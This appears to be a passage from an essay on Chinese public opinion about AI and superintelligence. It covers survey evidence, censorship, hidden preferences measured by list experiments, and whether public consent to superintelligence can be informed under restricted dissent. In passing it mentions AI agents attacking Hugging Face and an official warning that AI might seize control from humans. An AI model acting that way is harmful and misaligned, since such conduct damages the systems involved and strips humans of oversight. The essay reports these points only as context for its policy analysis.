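*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, recruited on message boards open only to each university's students. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports a survey of students and scholars in fields related to AI. It used "strong AI" to mean anything from human-level AI to superintelligence.

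| Survey | Question | Yes or agree | No or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence | Pause training for six months? | 33% | 31% |
| Corvino and Li | Pause large-scale AI worldwide for at least six months? | 35% | 43% |
| Corvino and Li | Worried that AI could threaten the human race? | 17% | 64% |
| Corvino and Li | Will AI one day be more intelligent than humans? | 50% | 33% |
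| Zeng and Sun | Can strong AI be achieved? | 76% | Not reported by Corvino and Li |

Corvino and Li compare their 35% with a YouGov poll in which 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause. But YouGov polled American adults in general, and students at Stanford or MIT might answer more like the students in Beijing than like other Americans.

The students' answers on extinction also depended on how the researchers asked. Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the wrong goals, came last among the listed causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. When the students ranked the dangers of AI alone, existential risk got the second-most first-place rankings, after surveillance and loss of privacy. These results are compatible, since a student can think that AI is unlikely to kill everyone and that this would be one of the worst things it could do.

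These surveys show that researchers can ask people in China about an AI pause and extinction, and that a substantial minority of educated people there say they want a pause. They can't show how many Chinese people agree. The most recent survey is from spring 2024, before DeepSeek's success and before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Who answers, and who may ask

The international surveys mostly reach people online, so their samples in poorer countries include too many young, urban and educated people. Stanford HAI notes that Gillespie and colleagues' respondents in Nigeria were much more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general. About a fifth of China's population is not online, and most of those people are old or live in the countryside. An online survey of 1,000 people could measure the views of office workers in Shanghai and Chengdu very precisely and still miss farmers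 in Gansu.

Chinese law also affects which questions foreigners can ask. Under rules that the National Bureau of Statistics issued in 2004, a foreign organisation may not carry out its own survey in China and must hire a licensed agency. For a social survey, as opposed to market research, the agency must also get the authorities to approve the project in advance and print the approval number on the first page of the questionnaire.

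A question about whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks could pass as market research, but one about whether the government should stop a Chinese laboratory from building superintelligence could not. A survey agency that depends on its licence would have good reason to refuse to ask the second question. Respondents who saw an official approval number above it might also wonder who would read their answers. Chinese researchers don't need the permit required for foreign clients' surveys, but they might still avoid the question to protect their careers.

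### Why Chinese respondents are so optimistic

Censorship and propaganda are an obvious explanation for Chinese optimism about AI, and comparisons with other countries can roughly test it. If people who have freer media but otherwise resemble Chinese respondents are just as optimistic, censorship and propaganda can't be the main cause.

The makeup of the samples explains some of the enthusiasm but probably not most of it. Gillespie and colleagues found that younger, richer and better educated people trust AI more, and online samples overrepresent all three groups. However, Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries remain after researchers control for age and education. That adjustment can't show what people who weren't online to answer think.

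Comparing emerging economies with advanced ones is more informative. In emerging economies, 84% of people accept AI and 57% trust it, compared with 65% and 39% in advanced ones. Acceptance in China is 27 points higher than in the advanced economies, but the average for emerging economies is also 19 points higher. China therefore shares about 70% of its lead in acceptance, and about 62% of its lead in trust, with emerging economies such as Brazil, India and South Africa.

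This calculation is crude because the emerging group includes China itself, as well as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and other countries that restrict the press. Indonesia is a better comparison. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, ranked Indonesia 127th of 180 countries in 2025 and China 178th. In the Ipsos survey, Indonesians and Chinese were the two most excited nationalities, and fewer than half of either felt nervous. Malaysia and Thailand, which both ranked above 90th for press freedom, were also among the most optimistic countries. Brazil, where the press is freer still, offers some evidence of a link between press freedom and lower enthusiasm. In the Edelman poll, 35% of Brazilians embraced the growing use of AI and 24% rejected it, which puts them between the Chinese and the Americans.

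People who grew up during China's economic boom may associate new technology with rising incomes. But a boom isn't necessary for high use of AI or trust in it. Nigeria has had a decade of weak growth, and its employees still report some of the highest levels of both, although the Nigerian sample was unusually urban and educated.

Practical benefits fit the pattern better. In emerging economies 80% of people use AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones, and 82% of Chinese respondents say they have seen or experienced its benefits. An AI tutor or a first medical opinion from AI is worth more to people who cannot easily get a human tutor or see a doctor. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) also supports this explanation, though it had only 60 Chinese and 52 German participants. The Chinese participants valued AI that raises living standards much more than the Germans did, but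 they also saw dangers and rated criminal misuse as a greater risk than the Germans did.

A general tendency to trust institutions may also play a part. Edelman (2026) averages people's trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations. China and the United Arab Emirates scored highest, at 80, followed by India at 74 and Indonesia and Saudi Arabia at 73. The United States scored 47 and Japan 38. People who say they trust nearly everything will probably say they trust AI too. But this doesn't fully separate the explanations, since press controls and fear of criticising institutions could both raise trust in all four.

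An essay in Asterisk suggests that what looks like optimism may be fear among people who lived through the 1990s, when Chinese state companies laid off tens of millions of workers. A clerk who rushes to learn the latest AI tool may love it or may be terrified of becoming useless. Worldwide, half of the employees surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. But fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents to a University College London survey worried that AI would make it harder to find a job, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). That is difficult to reconcile with the alarm about jobs in the official trade union newspaper, unless the people most at risk were not in the sample or did not want to admit their worry.

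Together, the comparisons suggest that people in China would be enthusiastic about AI products even with a free press, though perhaps somewhat less than they are now. Repeating the surveys in Taiwan would be a better test, because people there read Chinese but have a free press. Taiwan is much richer than the mainland, so researchers would have to compare people with similar incomes.

### When people hide what they think

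The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for people publicly stating a view they do not hold because their real view seems risky to express. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that each person who hides her opposition makes the opposition look smaller, which gives others more reason to hide theirs. A government can then appear secure until a small event reveals how many people were pretending, as happened in Eastern Europe in 1989.

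Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a national project to build superintelligence. Half of them do, and all 500 say so. Of the 500 opponents, 300 also claim to support it, so the pollster reports 80% support. Only 500 of the 800 people who said yes (62.5%) were sincere. All 200 who said no were sincere, because nobody had a reason to fake opposition.

A pollster normally knows only the stated support, here 80%, and has to guess what share of opponents falsely claimed to be supporters. If stated support is *s* and that share is *f*, true support is (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

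| Opponents who claim to support the project | True support when stated support is 80% |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 33% |

The same survey result could come from a population largely in favour or one largely against, but the second would require a large share of opponents to lie. If only one opponent in five lies, the headline figure is nearly right.

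The example also shows why critical answers are more informative than approving ones when people are under pressure only to approve. If Chinese students were at all afraid to say they supported a pause, actual support in that group would be at least the 35% reported.

### Counting without confessing

A list experiment lets people reveal a sensitive opinion without stating it. Researchers give one randomly chosen group four harmless statements, such as "I have visited Shanghai", and give a second group the same four plus the sensitive one. They ask each person how many of the statements are true for them, but not which ones.

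Suppose the first group's average is 1.9 and the second group's is 2.4. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the extra 0.5 comes from the added statement, so about 50% of people agree with it. If 80% say yes when asked directly, roughly 30% of people are hiding their opposition, as in the imaginary superintelligence poll.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread in the counts (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. A direct question put to 1,000 people has a margin of about two and a half points. To reduce the list experiment's margin to three points, researchers would need about 17,000 people in total.

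Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of their respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50% to 70% in the list experiments. They consider even the lower figures an upper limit, since some people may not trust the list either, and they advise scholars to stop measuring political opinion in China with direct questions. An earlier online study by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) found gaps of about 25 percentage points on similar questions.

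Other researchers doubt that lying explains all of these gaps. People may count carelessly when a list gets longer, which lowers the estimate even if nobody has anything to hide. Timothy Frye and colleagues found evidence of this in Russia in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023). Their lists put support for Vladimir Putin 10 to 20 points below ordinary polls, but the method also produced low figures on subjects that people had no reason to lie about. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed 30 years of list experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020) and found that the typical distortion was under 10 points.

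List experiments aren't the only evidence of some falsification in China. In *Lying or Believing?* (2016), Junyan Jiang and Dali Yang used a national survey that was under way in 2006 when the Party removed Shanghai's leader in a purge. Afterwards, Shanghai residents expressed more support for the authorities, but their answers to less direct questions indicated that their real support had fallen. The gap was widest among people who had other sources of information and were vulnerable to state punishment. If the same held for AI, the engineers and academics who know most about its risks would be among the least candid respondents.

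### Is AI sensitive enough to lie about?

Support for the Party is among the most sensitive topics a survey can raise, while saying whether AI products are useful carries little risk, so it would be a mistake to subtract 30 points from every Chinese result on AI. In a 2018 survey of 8,000 people by the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent, 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy (Soo, 2018, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*). The students in Corvino and Li's survey named surveillance as their main worry about AI, even though they had given their WeChat IDs to be paid.

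Corvino and Li are more cautious about two of their questions. They found that 85.3% of students wanted the government to regulate AI and 60.7% did not believe AI would be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. Both answers match official policy, so a student who was afraid to disagree with it would have given the same reply as one who sincerely agreed. However, 82% of respondents in an American poll also favoured regulation.

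A question about stopping superintelligence could fall anywhere between these extremes, depending on its wording. "Should all countries stop until scientists can prove it safe?" resembles what Chinese scientists have signed openly. A citizen who answers yes to "Should China stop even if the United States continues?" opposes a national priority and accepts second place. The date also matters, because Beijing had no well-known position on a slowdown when the students answered in 2024. Since September 2026, the foreign ministry and Global Times have attacked an American proposal for one, so a student who supports a pause today might worry about seeming to agree with Dario Amodei.

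Researchers could find out whether people hide their views by asking both questions directly and in lists, and could add a list on a harmless topic to measure careless counting. A small gap between the direct and list answers would mean that ordinary polls on the subject are usable. Researchers would still not know whether people had ever heard the arguments against the project.

### Arguments that respondents have never heard

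In the imaginary poll, a perfect list experiment would show that true support was 50%, not the stated 80%. Now suppose that 200 of the 500 sincere supporters have never heard that developers might be unable to control a superintelligence and would change their minds if they had, while 50 opponents have never heard the best case for it and would become supporters if they had. Informed support would then be 350 out of 1,000, or 35%.

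Even complete anonymity would not reveal the 35%, because the 200 supporters are not hiding anything and a list only allows people to report the opinions they already have. Informed support could also be higher than 50%, if 200 opponents had heard only horror stories and would drop their objections after hearing a fair account.

To estimate informed support, researchers would have to give respondents the arguments. They could give half of them, chosen at random, a page with the strongest cases for and against building superintelligence, then ask everyone the same question. Students in Beijing changed their opinions after they began reading uncensored news, and official television reports moved Chinese viewers' opinions closer to government policy, so views on AI may change too.

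Some of the material would be easy to get past the authorities. TC260's safety framework already says that AI might try to seize control from humans, so a survey agency could quote it with little risk. It would be difficult to get approval for the argument that China should therefore stop, which the framework doesn't make. If officials removed that argument, the experiment would show how people react to a danger after reading only the government's solution to it.

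## Whether consent can be informed when dissent is restricted

Suppose a survey agency got permission to ask about superintelligence and found that 80% of Chinese adults wanted their country to build it. Some people would accept this as the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. Others would dismiss it because of the controls on what Chinese citizens can read and say. Their argument runs as follows:

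1. Nobody should build superintelligence without the public's consent.
2. Consent counts only if people give it freely and know enough about what they are agreeing to.
3. People know enough only if they can reach serious arguments against the plan.
4. Chinese controls keep some of those arguments from the public.
5. Therefore, apparent Chinese support for superintelligence does not count as consent.

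The fourth step does not necessarily follow from the third. People who cannot access some of the arguments against a plan may still have access to others that are just as serious, so whether their consent is informed depends largely on which arguments are missing.

### Can a public consent at all?

A patient who agrees to an operation gives up a right of her own, but a citizen who votes for superintelligence also exposes her neighbour and people in Peru who had no vote, and she cannot consent on their behalf. If the first premise required every person's consent, nobody could ever meet it, and the same standard would rule out most dams and motorways.

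Governments sometimes claim that people consent tacitly by staying in the country and obeying its laws. David Hume ridiculed this idea in 1748 by comparing such people to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man can leave only by jumping into the sea, so staying on board hardly shows that he accepts the captain's authority.

A public can authorise a decision by making it through a procedure that also binds the people who lose. This authorisation means something only if the side that wants to refuse can win. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017) distinguishes influence from empowerment. Citizens have influence when officials listen to them and may change their minds as a result, and empowerment when they hold votes or rights of their own.

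An opinion poll can at most influence a decision, so even if 80% of respondents sincerely supported superintelligence, their answers would not authorise it in China or the United States. But Americans can vote out legislators who ignore them, while Chinese citizens have no competitive national elections.

The first premise is more plausible if it requires authorisation instead of consent. It still faces the objection that a ban also harms people who never agreed to it. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed halt would give up useful AI capabilities and might last for decades. Someone could die during the halt from a disease that superintelligence could have cured, without having consented to the delay. The usual reply is that a later public can lift a ban but may be unable to undo a superintelligence. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the builders, but it does not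 help people who die before the ban is lifted.

### When power produces its own support

Voters elect governments without knowing much about economics or defence, and few people think this invalidates the result. The second premise sets a higher standard for superintelligence because voters might never get a second vote on it, whereas they can remove a bad government a few years later.

That premise also requires people to choose freely. The British philosopher Bernard Williams takes it as an axiom in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that the power to coerce people cannot justify its own use. A state that tells its subjects they would be wrong to resist owes each of them a justification. Because a state can also drill people into accepting its power, their acceptance alone does not show that the justification is good.

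Williams therefore proposes what he calls the critical theory principle, which holds that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power does not count if that power produced the acceptance. The Party might, for example, cite public trust to justify taking charge of a superintelligence. If people trust the Party because its censors have hidden the reasons not to, then under this principle their trust cannot justify giving it that power.

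This does not discredit everything that people learn from the state. Chinese children must attend school, and a child who learns there that smoking causes cancer has a sound belief, which nobody uses to justify the state's power over her. A lesson that only the Party can keep AI safe would be different, because the state could use it to justify that power.

Williams concedes that it is difficult to decide what counts as "produced by" coercive power. In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey proposes testing whether people would still accept their rulers' claim to authority if they were not subject to force. People in China would probably still accept AI products without coercion, since other emerging economies share most of China's enthusiasm for them, but nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

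The test is also hard to apply to people who have lived under the controls all their lives. Different schools and newspapers would have made them rather different people, whom researchers cannot interview. A more modest approach is to give today's citizens the missing information. The Beijing students who began reading uncensored news came to trust their government less, which suggests that censorship had produced some of their earlier trust. That result doesn't measure trust in AI, but people would need to trust their government before letting it control a superintelligence.

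The principle allows that a government without free elections can be legitimate, and Williams thinks that legitimate non-liberal states have existed and perhaps still do. But he argues that in modern conditions such states generally fail to justify themselves to their subjects, and he defends free speech partly because citizens need to find out whether their state justifies itself to them.

### Official warnings already disclose the danger

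A defender of the Chinese system can reply that the public has already heard the most important argument against superintelligence. Xi has spoken about the risk of losing control of AI, and a government committee has published a warning that AI might try to seize control from humans. Some American leaders have been much more dismissive. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

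These warnings are valuable, and a critic who ignores them misdescribes China. They disclose the danger, but whether they are enough depends on the third premise, which Mill (1859) defends at length in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*. He writes, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill argues that a person who cannot answer the opposing reasons, or doesn't know what they are, has no grounds for preferring his own opinion and ought to suspend judgement.

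Mill adds that people need to hear the other side from somebody who believes it and will defend it as well as possible. He thinks it is not enough to hear it from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and alongside their refutations. The Chinese safety framework warns that AI might escape control and then lists measures that developers and regulators should take. A reader learns about the danger from people who think they can prevent it, but doesn't hear from anyone who has studied the same measures and thinks they will fail.

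Mill makes an exception for geometry, where all the argument is on one side, but experts disagree about superintelligence. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents evidently put the chance lower. A public that heard from only one side would not know about this disagreement.

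Letting specialists follow the dispute may not be enough for informed public consent if they cannot dissent publicly. Chinese scientists read foreign journals, sign international letters and advise the government. Mill discusses a similar arrangement in the Catholic Church of his day, which allowed trusted clergy to read heretical books so that they could answer them but kept such books from most of the laity. He objects that nobody can know whether an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors get a chance to show that it isn't. If a Chinese specialist privately concludes that the official safeguards are worthless but cannot say so in public, everyone else will go on assuming that the specialists are satisfied.

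China's experience with air pollution shows that a government can acknowledge a danger and still silence a critic. The premier declared war on pollution in March 2014. A year later Chai Jing, a former state television journalist, released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog. The environment minister praised it, and it drew more than 100 million views within days. The film blamed state oil companies and weak enforcement, and about a week after its release the authorities had it removed from Chinese video sites.

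For a week, a huge audience could see domestic criticism of how the government had handled a danger it acknowledged. Afterwards people still knew that smog was harmful, but they had lost easy access to the best-known account of who was responsible. A patient is in a similar position if the leaflet with her medicine lists every side effect but nobody is allowed to tell her that the factory failed its last inspection.

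### Which arguments are missing?

The fourth premise is well supported for Chinese politics in general but much less so for AI. Of the five claims about AI risk, the most clearly missing are calls for Beijing to stop first and for citizens to organise, and even these may be missing because few people in China want to make them.

Critics of the plan almost certainly cannot argue publicly in China that the Communist Party should not be trusted with a superintelligence. Their objection, which has little to do with AI itself, would be that a ruling party that no election can remove would gain a tool that might make it impossible to remove by any means. An American can publish the same argument about the White House or OpenAI under her own name, but in China it directly challenges the Party's rule. Mint describes political security as the centre of Beijing's concerns about AI, so officials are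 unlikely to treat the argument as part of a technical debate.

This helps close the gap between the third and fourth steps. Chinese readers can find serious arguments that superintelligence might escape its makers' control, but they have much less access to arguments about what the makers might do with a superintelligence that obeys them. A person needs both kinds of argument before she can authorise a particular government to build one. Under Williams's principle the second kind matters more, because it directly concerns the power that her support is supposed to justify.

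To some extent, this turns a debate about AI into one about the Chinese constitution, which a sceptic could object to. The same holds elsewhere. Americans asked to let a private company build superintelligence would also want to know who could overrule its chief executive.

### No public is well informed

Many people in free countries know very little about public affairs. If informed consent requires them to know more, no public has ever given it. The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that this ignorance can be rational, because one vote almost never decides an election and learning about policy takes time. In *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters* (1996), Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter found that Americans' political knowledge was generally modest and had changed little in half a century.

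American leaders and companies also talk about AI risk in ways that suit them. Scher and colleagues collect some of their statements. Sam Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk has indicated that he builds AI because others would do so without him. All three run companies that are trying to build more powerful systems. Their warnings might be sincere, or might make their products sound impressive and their companies indispensable. Politicians who want a national lead in AI have an incentive to play down the danger.

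An American who believes whatever her favourite executive or politician tells her is no better informed than a Chinese citizen who believes Xinhua. But her ignorance may last only because nobody has corrected it yet or she wasn't paying attention, while the Chinese citizen's can last because people in power stop or punish those who would correct it.

OpenAI's treatment of departing employees falls between the two. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the company had asked them to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. A private company was keeping information from the public in a country with a free press. After the report, OpenAI apologised, said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the promise.

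Correction happens in China too, but often less directly. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the retired army surgeon Jiang Yanyong wrote to Chinese broadcasters that officials were hiding cases in Beijing. They did not use his letter, but the American magazine *Time* did. Within two weeks the government had dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and admitted to far more cases. The next year the authorities detained Jiang for weeks after he wrote a letter about the Tiananmen massacre.

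These examples suggest judging any public's ignorance by whether someone who discovered the mistake could publish a correction where the people who believe it would see it, and by what she would risk in doing so. American trade secrets and Chinese censorship both increase that risk, but a court or a rival newspaper can expose what an American company keeps secret, while in China the courts and newspapers answer to the same Party as the censors.

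Freedom to criticise gives a public a better chance of becoming informed, but it doesn't guarantee that Americans are informed. People may not read corrections, and a good argument can go unnoticed among the many bad ones that a free press publishes. If a majority of Americans supported superintelligence, it would therefore also be necessary to check whether people had understood the case against it.

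### Is it condescending to discount Chinese opinion?

The conclusion that people cannot give informed consent when dissent is restricted can sound like an insult to more than a billion people, because it seems to dismiss their opinions on account of the newspapers they read. A woman in Chengdu may follow AI more closely than a foreign critic who has never been there, and she may well know which parts of the evening news to ignore.

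Criminal trials are a useful comparison. If the prosecution hides important evidence, an appeal court can set aside the verdict without suggesting that the jurors were stupid, because the fault is the prosecution's. Setting the verdict aside also doesn't prove that the defendant was innocent, and the jury at a second trial may convict him again.

Discounting Chinese support should work the same way. Chinese people might still support superintelligence after hearing everything, and discounting their support is not evidence that they secretly oppose it. Support can also count to some degree, so "does not count" is too crude. If 80% of people supported the project in anonymous surveys after reading the warnings now available in China, this would be some evidence of what an informed public would think, though not enough to authorise an irreversible decision.

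The charge of condescension is fair when people apply the standard selectively. If state media turned against superintelligence and 80% of Chinese respondents then called for a ban, that majority would deserve as much suspicion as the earlier one, though Western campaigners would be tempted to celebrate it.

The United States and China would have to agree in advance on the conditions for valid public support and apply them to both countries. If Washington could declare Chinese support worthless at will, it would have a veto over a rival's technology while American companies tried to extend their lead, and Chinese officials would be right to object. American polls could also fail these conditions, for instance if companies had concealed accidents in their laboratories.

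### Can good results replace open debate?

Many Chinese citizens might say that they judge their government by its results, and its record on air pollution partly supports that approach. Researchers at the University of Chicago estimate that fine-particle pollution in China fell by about 40% between 2013 and 2020, even though censors had removed the most famous film about it. The government also acted without a referendum when it slowed the spread of robotaxis after a failure in Wuhan.

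Beijing residents could see smog and feel it in their throats, and from 2008 the American embassy published its own hourly readings. When the government's measures failed, people noticed, and officials could try again. With superintelligence, the results would arrive only after the decision to build it, and if they were bad enough, nobody could use them to choose better next time. A good record on smog is therefore a reason to expect competent administration, but it is little evidence of how a government would handle a danger that left no chance to correct mistakes.

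Good results also differ from permission. A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking has wronged her even if she recovers.

Consultation is a more promising substitute, because it takes place before the decision. *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011), by He and Warren, introduced the idea of "authoritarian deliberation", in which rulers invite citizens to discuss a policy and may be persuaded by them but keep the power to decide. By 2017 they could point to extensive use of it in China. A Chinese legal database contained 193 official documents on public hearings from 2001, 1,833 from 2010 and 1,476 from 2016.

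Their explanation is mainly practical. Officials who only give orders learn too little about what people want, and open discussion gives them information, calms disputes and spreads the blame for unpopular decisions. The same leadership that tightened controls on dissent after 2012 also told lower levels of government to consult more.

Participedia, an online encyclopedia of public participation, notes that officials and elites influence the agenda, procedure and outcome of many Chinese consultations. It names the township of Zeguo, in Zhejiang province, as an exception.

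### The Zeguo experiment

In 2005 Zeguo's leaders were considering thirty building projects, including roads, bridges, parks and sewage works. The projects would cost about 137 million yuan in total, and the township expected to raise about 40 million. The leaders promised to fund the projects that a random sample of residents rated highest after a day of discussion. Fishkin, He and Siu (*Public Consultation through Deliberation in China*, 2006) believe this was the first time a government had run a deliberative poll itself and then carried out the results as policy.

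Fishkin, He and colleagues (2010) describe the method in *Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place*. The organisers drew 275 people from the household register and paid each participant 50 yuan, then worth about six dollars. Participants first filled in a questionnaire and received briefing papers with arguments for and against every project. On the day, 257 people turned up. They met in sixteen small groups, led by local teachers who had learned not to reveal their own opinions, and prepared questions for panels of competing experts. They then rated the projects again in a second, confidential questionnaire, which 235 completed.

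| What Fishkin and colleagues measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to four questions about the township | 31% | 42% |
| Average rating of sewage projects (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Average rating of a new main road through several villages (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Average rating of a showpiece town square, second stage (0 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Support moved towards projects that would benefit the whole township. It did not move towards the initial opinions of men, business owners or the better educated, as it might have if they had dominated the discussion. The township built the twelve highest-rated projects and no others. Jiang Zhaohua, the local Party secretary, had not expected people to care so much about sewage, but he was pleased with the outcome. "Although I gave up some final decision-making power, we gain more power back," he said.

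The knowledge gain was modest. Guessing would have scored about 24% on those four questions, and people still got most answers wrong after a day of discussion. Two-thirds of the participants were men, because households could choose who took part. The household register presumably also left out many of the 120,000 migrants who made up half the township's population. Fishkin and colleagues had helped to organise the event they were judging, and they had no comparison group that skipped the discussion. Still, these weaknesses don't easily account for the construction of the twelve projects or the surprise of the official who had promised to build them.

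Zeguo repeated the exercise in 2006. In 2008 it opened the whole township budget to discussion, and 75 of the 97 deputies to the local people's congress watched before adjusting it. Participatory budgeting has since spread far beyond Zeguo. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025) describes a study of a Chinese programme that reached more than 20 million residents.

### Could a Zeguo poll decide on superintelligence?

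A random sample of 1,000 people represents a country about as accurately as it represents a city, so China's size is not the obstacle to informed public consent. The government could invite such a sample to Beijing for a week and let them question Zeng Yi, Dario Amodei (by video link) and an engineer from Moonshot.

A bigger problem is that officials set the agenda. They designed all thirty of Zeguo's projects, and the township was going to build some of them whatever people said. Participants could rank sewage above a town square, but they could not decide to build nothing. For superintelligence, the option not to build it matters most. If a panel could only choose between a project in Beijing and one in Shanghai, its choice would do little to authorise building superintelligence at all.

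He and Warren report that Chinese elites decide what people may deliberate about and where, and that most of the permitted subjects are local. These limits can change. In 2005, He proposed using public forums to deal with citizens' petitions, but participants at a workshop in Beijing dismissed the idea as too idealistic because officials regarded petitions almost as a matter of national security. About ten years later, several local governments were using citizens' juries for this purpose. AI policy could conceivably open to public deliberation in the same way.

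National laws and regulations have also changed after consultation. Regulators revised the 2023 draft rules on generative AI, though the changes mostly helped developers. In *Listening and Learning*, Teets (2024) studied the revision of the Charity Law in 2022 and 2023. After the first draft, experts and charities held about ten meetings and called for easier public fundraising. The final law lets a charity apply to raise money from the public after one year instead of two.

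The experts were less successful at setting the agenda. By the last round of meetings, they had dropped tax policy and were discussing which level of government should supervise charities, a question that had previously interested officials much more than experts. Teets compared how often each topic came up in the drafts and meeting reports, which cannot prove who influenced whom. The pattern resembles a negotiation over details, in which nobody questions whether the government should supervise charities at all.

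Teets also finds that under Xi the government prefers private comments and invited experts to open discussion among citizens, and treats attempts to shape collective discussion of policy as a political threat. This removes much of what made Zeguo valuable, since participants there changed their minds partly by talking to one another. Officials would learn what people think from a million separate comments on a government website, but the commenters would not learn what anyone else thinks.

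Another reason for doubt comes from He and Warren's own theory that officials deliberate with people whose cooperation they need. Zeguo's leaders had good reason to consult residents first, because villagers blocked the roads and rioted in a nearby town that gave land to chemical plants without consulting anyone. But a superintelligence project needs chips, electricity and a few thousand engineers, and most citizens could not obstruct it. The government needs far more cooperation to put AI into workplaces, so a deliberative poll on robotaxis or layoffs seems much more likely than one on whether to build superintelligence.

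### Three publics compared

Imagine three groups whose members all say yes to superintelligence.

The woman in Chengdu has read Xi's warning about loss of control and a translation of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She has never come across a Chinese critic who thinks the government's safeguards will fail, because those who think so keep quiet.

Anyone in Ohio can read such critics of the American government and American companies, but few people do. Most voters there vaguely think superintelligence is a very good chatbot, and they support it because a senator they like does.

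The third group is a citizens' panel in Hangzhou. Two hundred randomly chosen people spend ten days with Chinese and foreign experts and hear the full case against the project, including the argument that no ruling party should control such a system. They vote 120 to 80 to go ahead. The government announces the 120 votes but forbids the 80 members who voted against from publishing their reasons.

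| | What people know | What could correct a mistake | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu | The danger and the official remedy | A critic willing to take a risk, or a foreign source | Domestic criticism of the remedy |
| Ohio | Very little | Any journalist, scientist or rival politician whom people notice | Attention |
| Hangzhou panel | Nearly everything | For panel members, each other; for the public, almost nothing | The minority's reasons |

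The panel members come closest to informed consent, and the 120 who voted yes probably gave it for themselves. But other residents of Hangzhou have learned only that 120 strangers were in favour. They cannot check whether the organisers chose fair experts or whether the 80 in the minority found a flaw that the majority missed. If the government published the minority's report and promised beforehand to accept a no vote, the panel could come closer to authorising the project than anything Ohio has done.

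Voters in Ohio know less than the woman in Chengdu, so their consent is weaker evidence of considered judgement. Their position is easier to improve, though, because a serious accident or a good television series could get millions of them to read what is already in the library. The same accident would lead the woman in Chengdu to look for criticism of her own government's safeguards, but critics would first need to be able to publish it safely.
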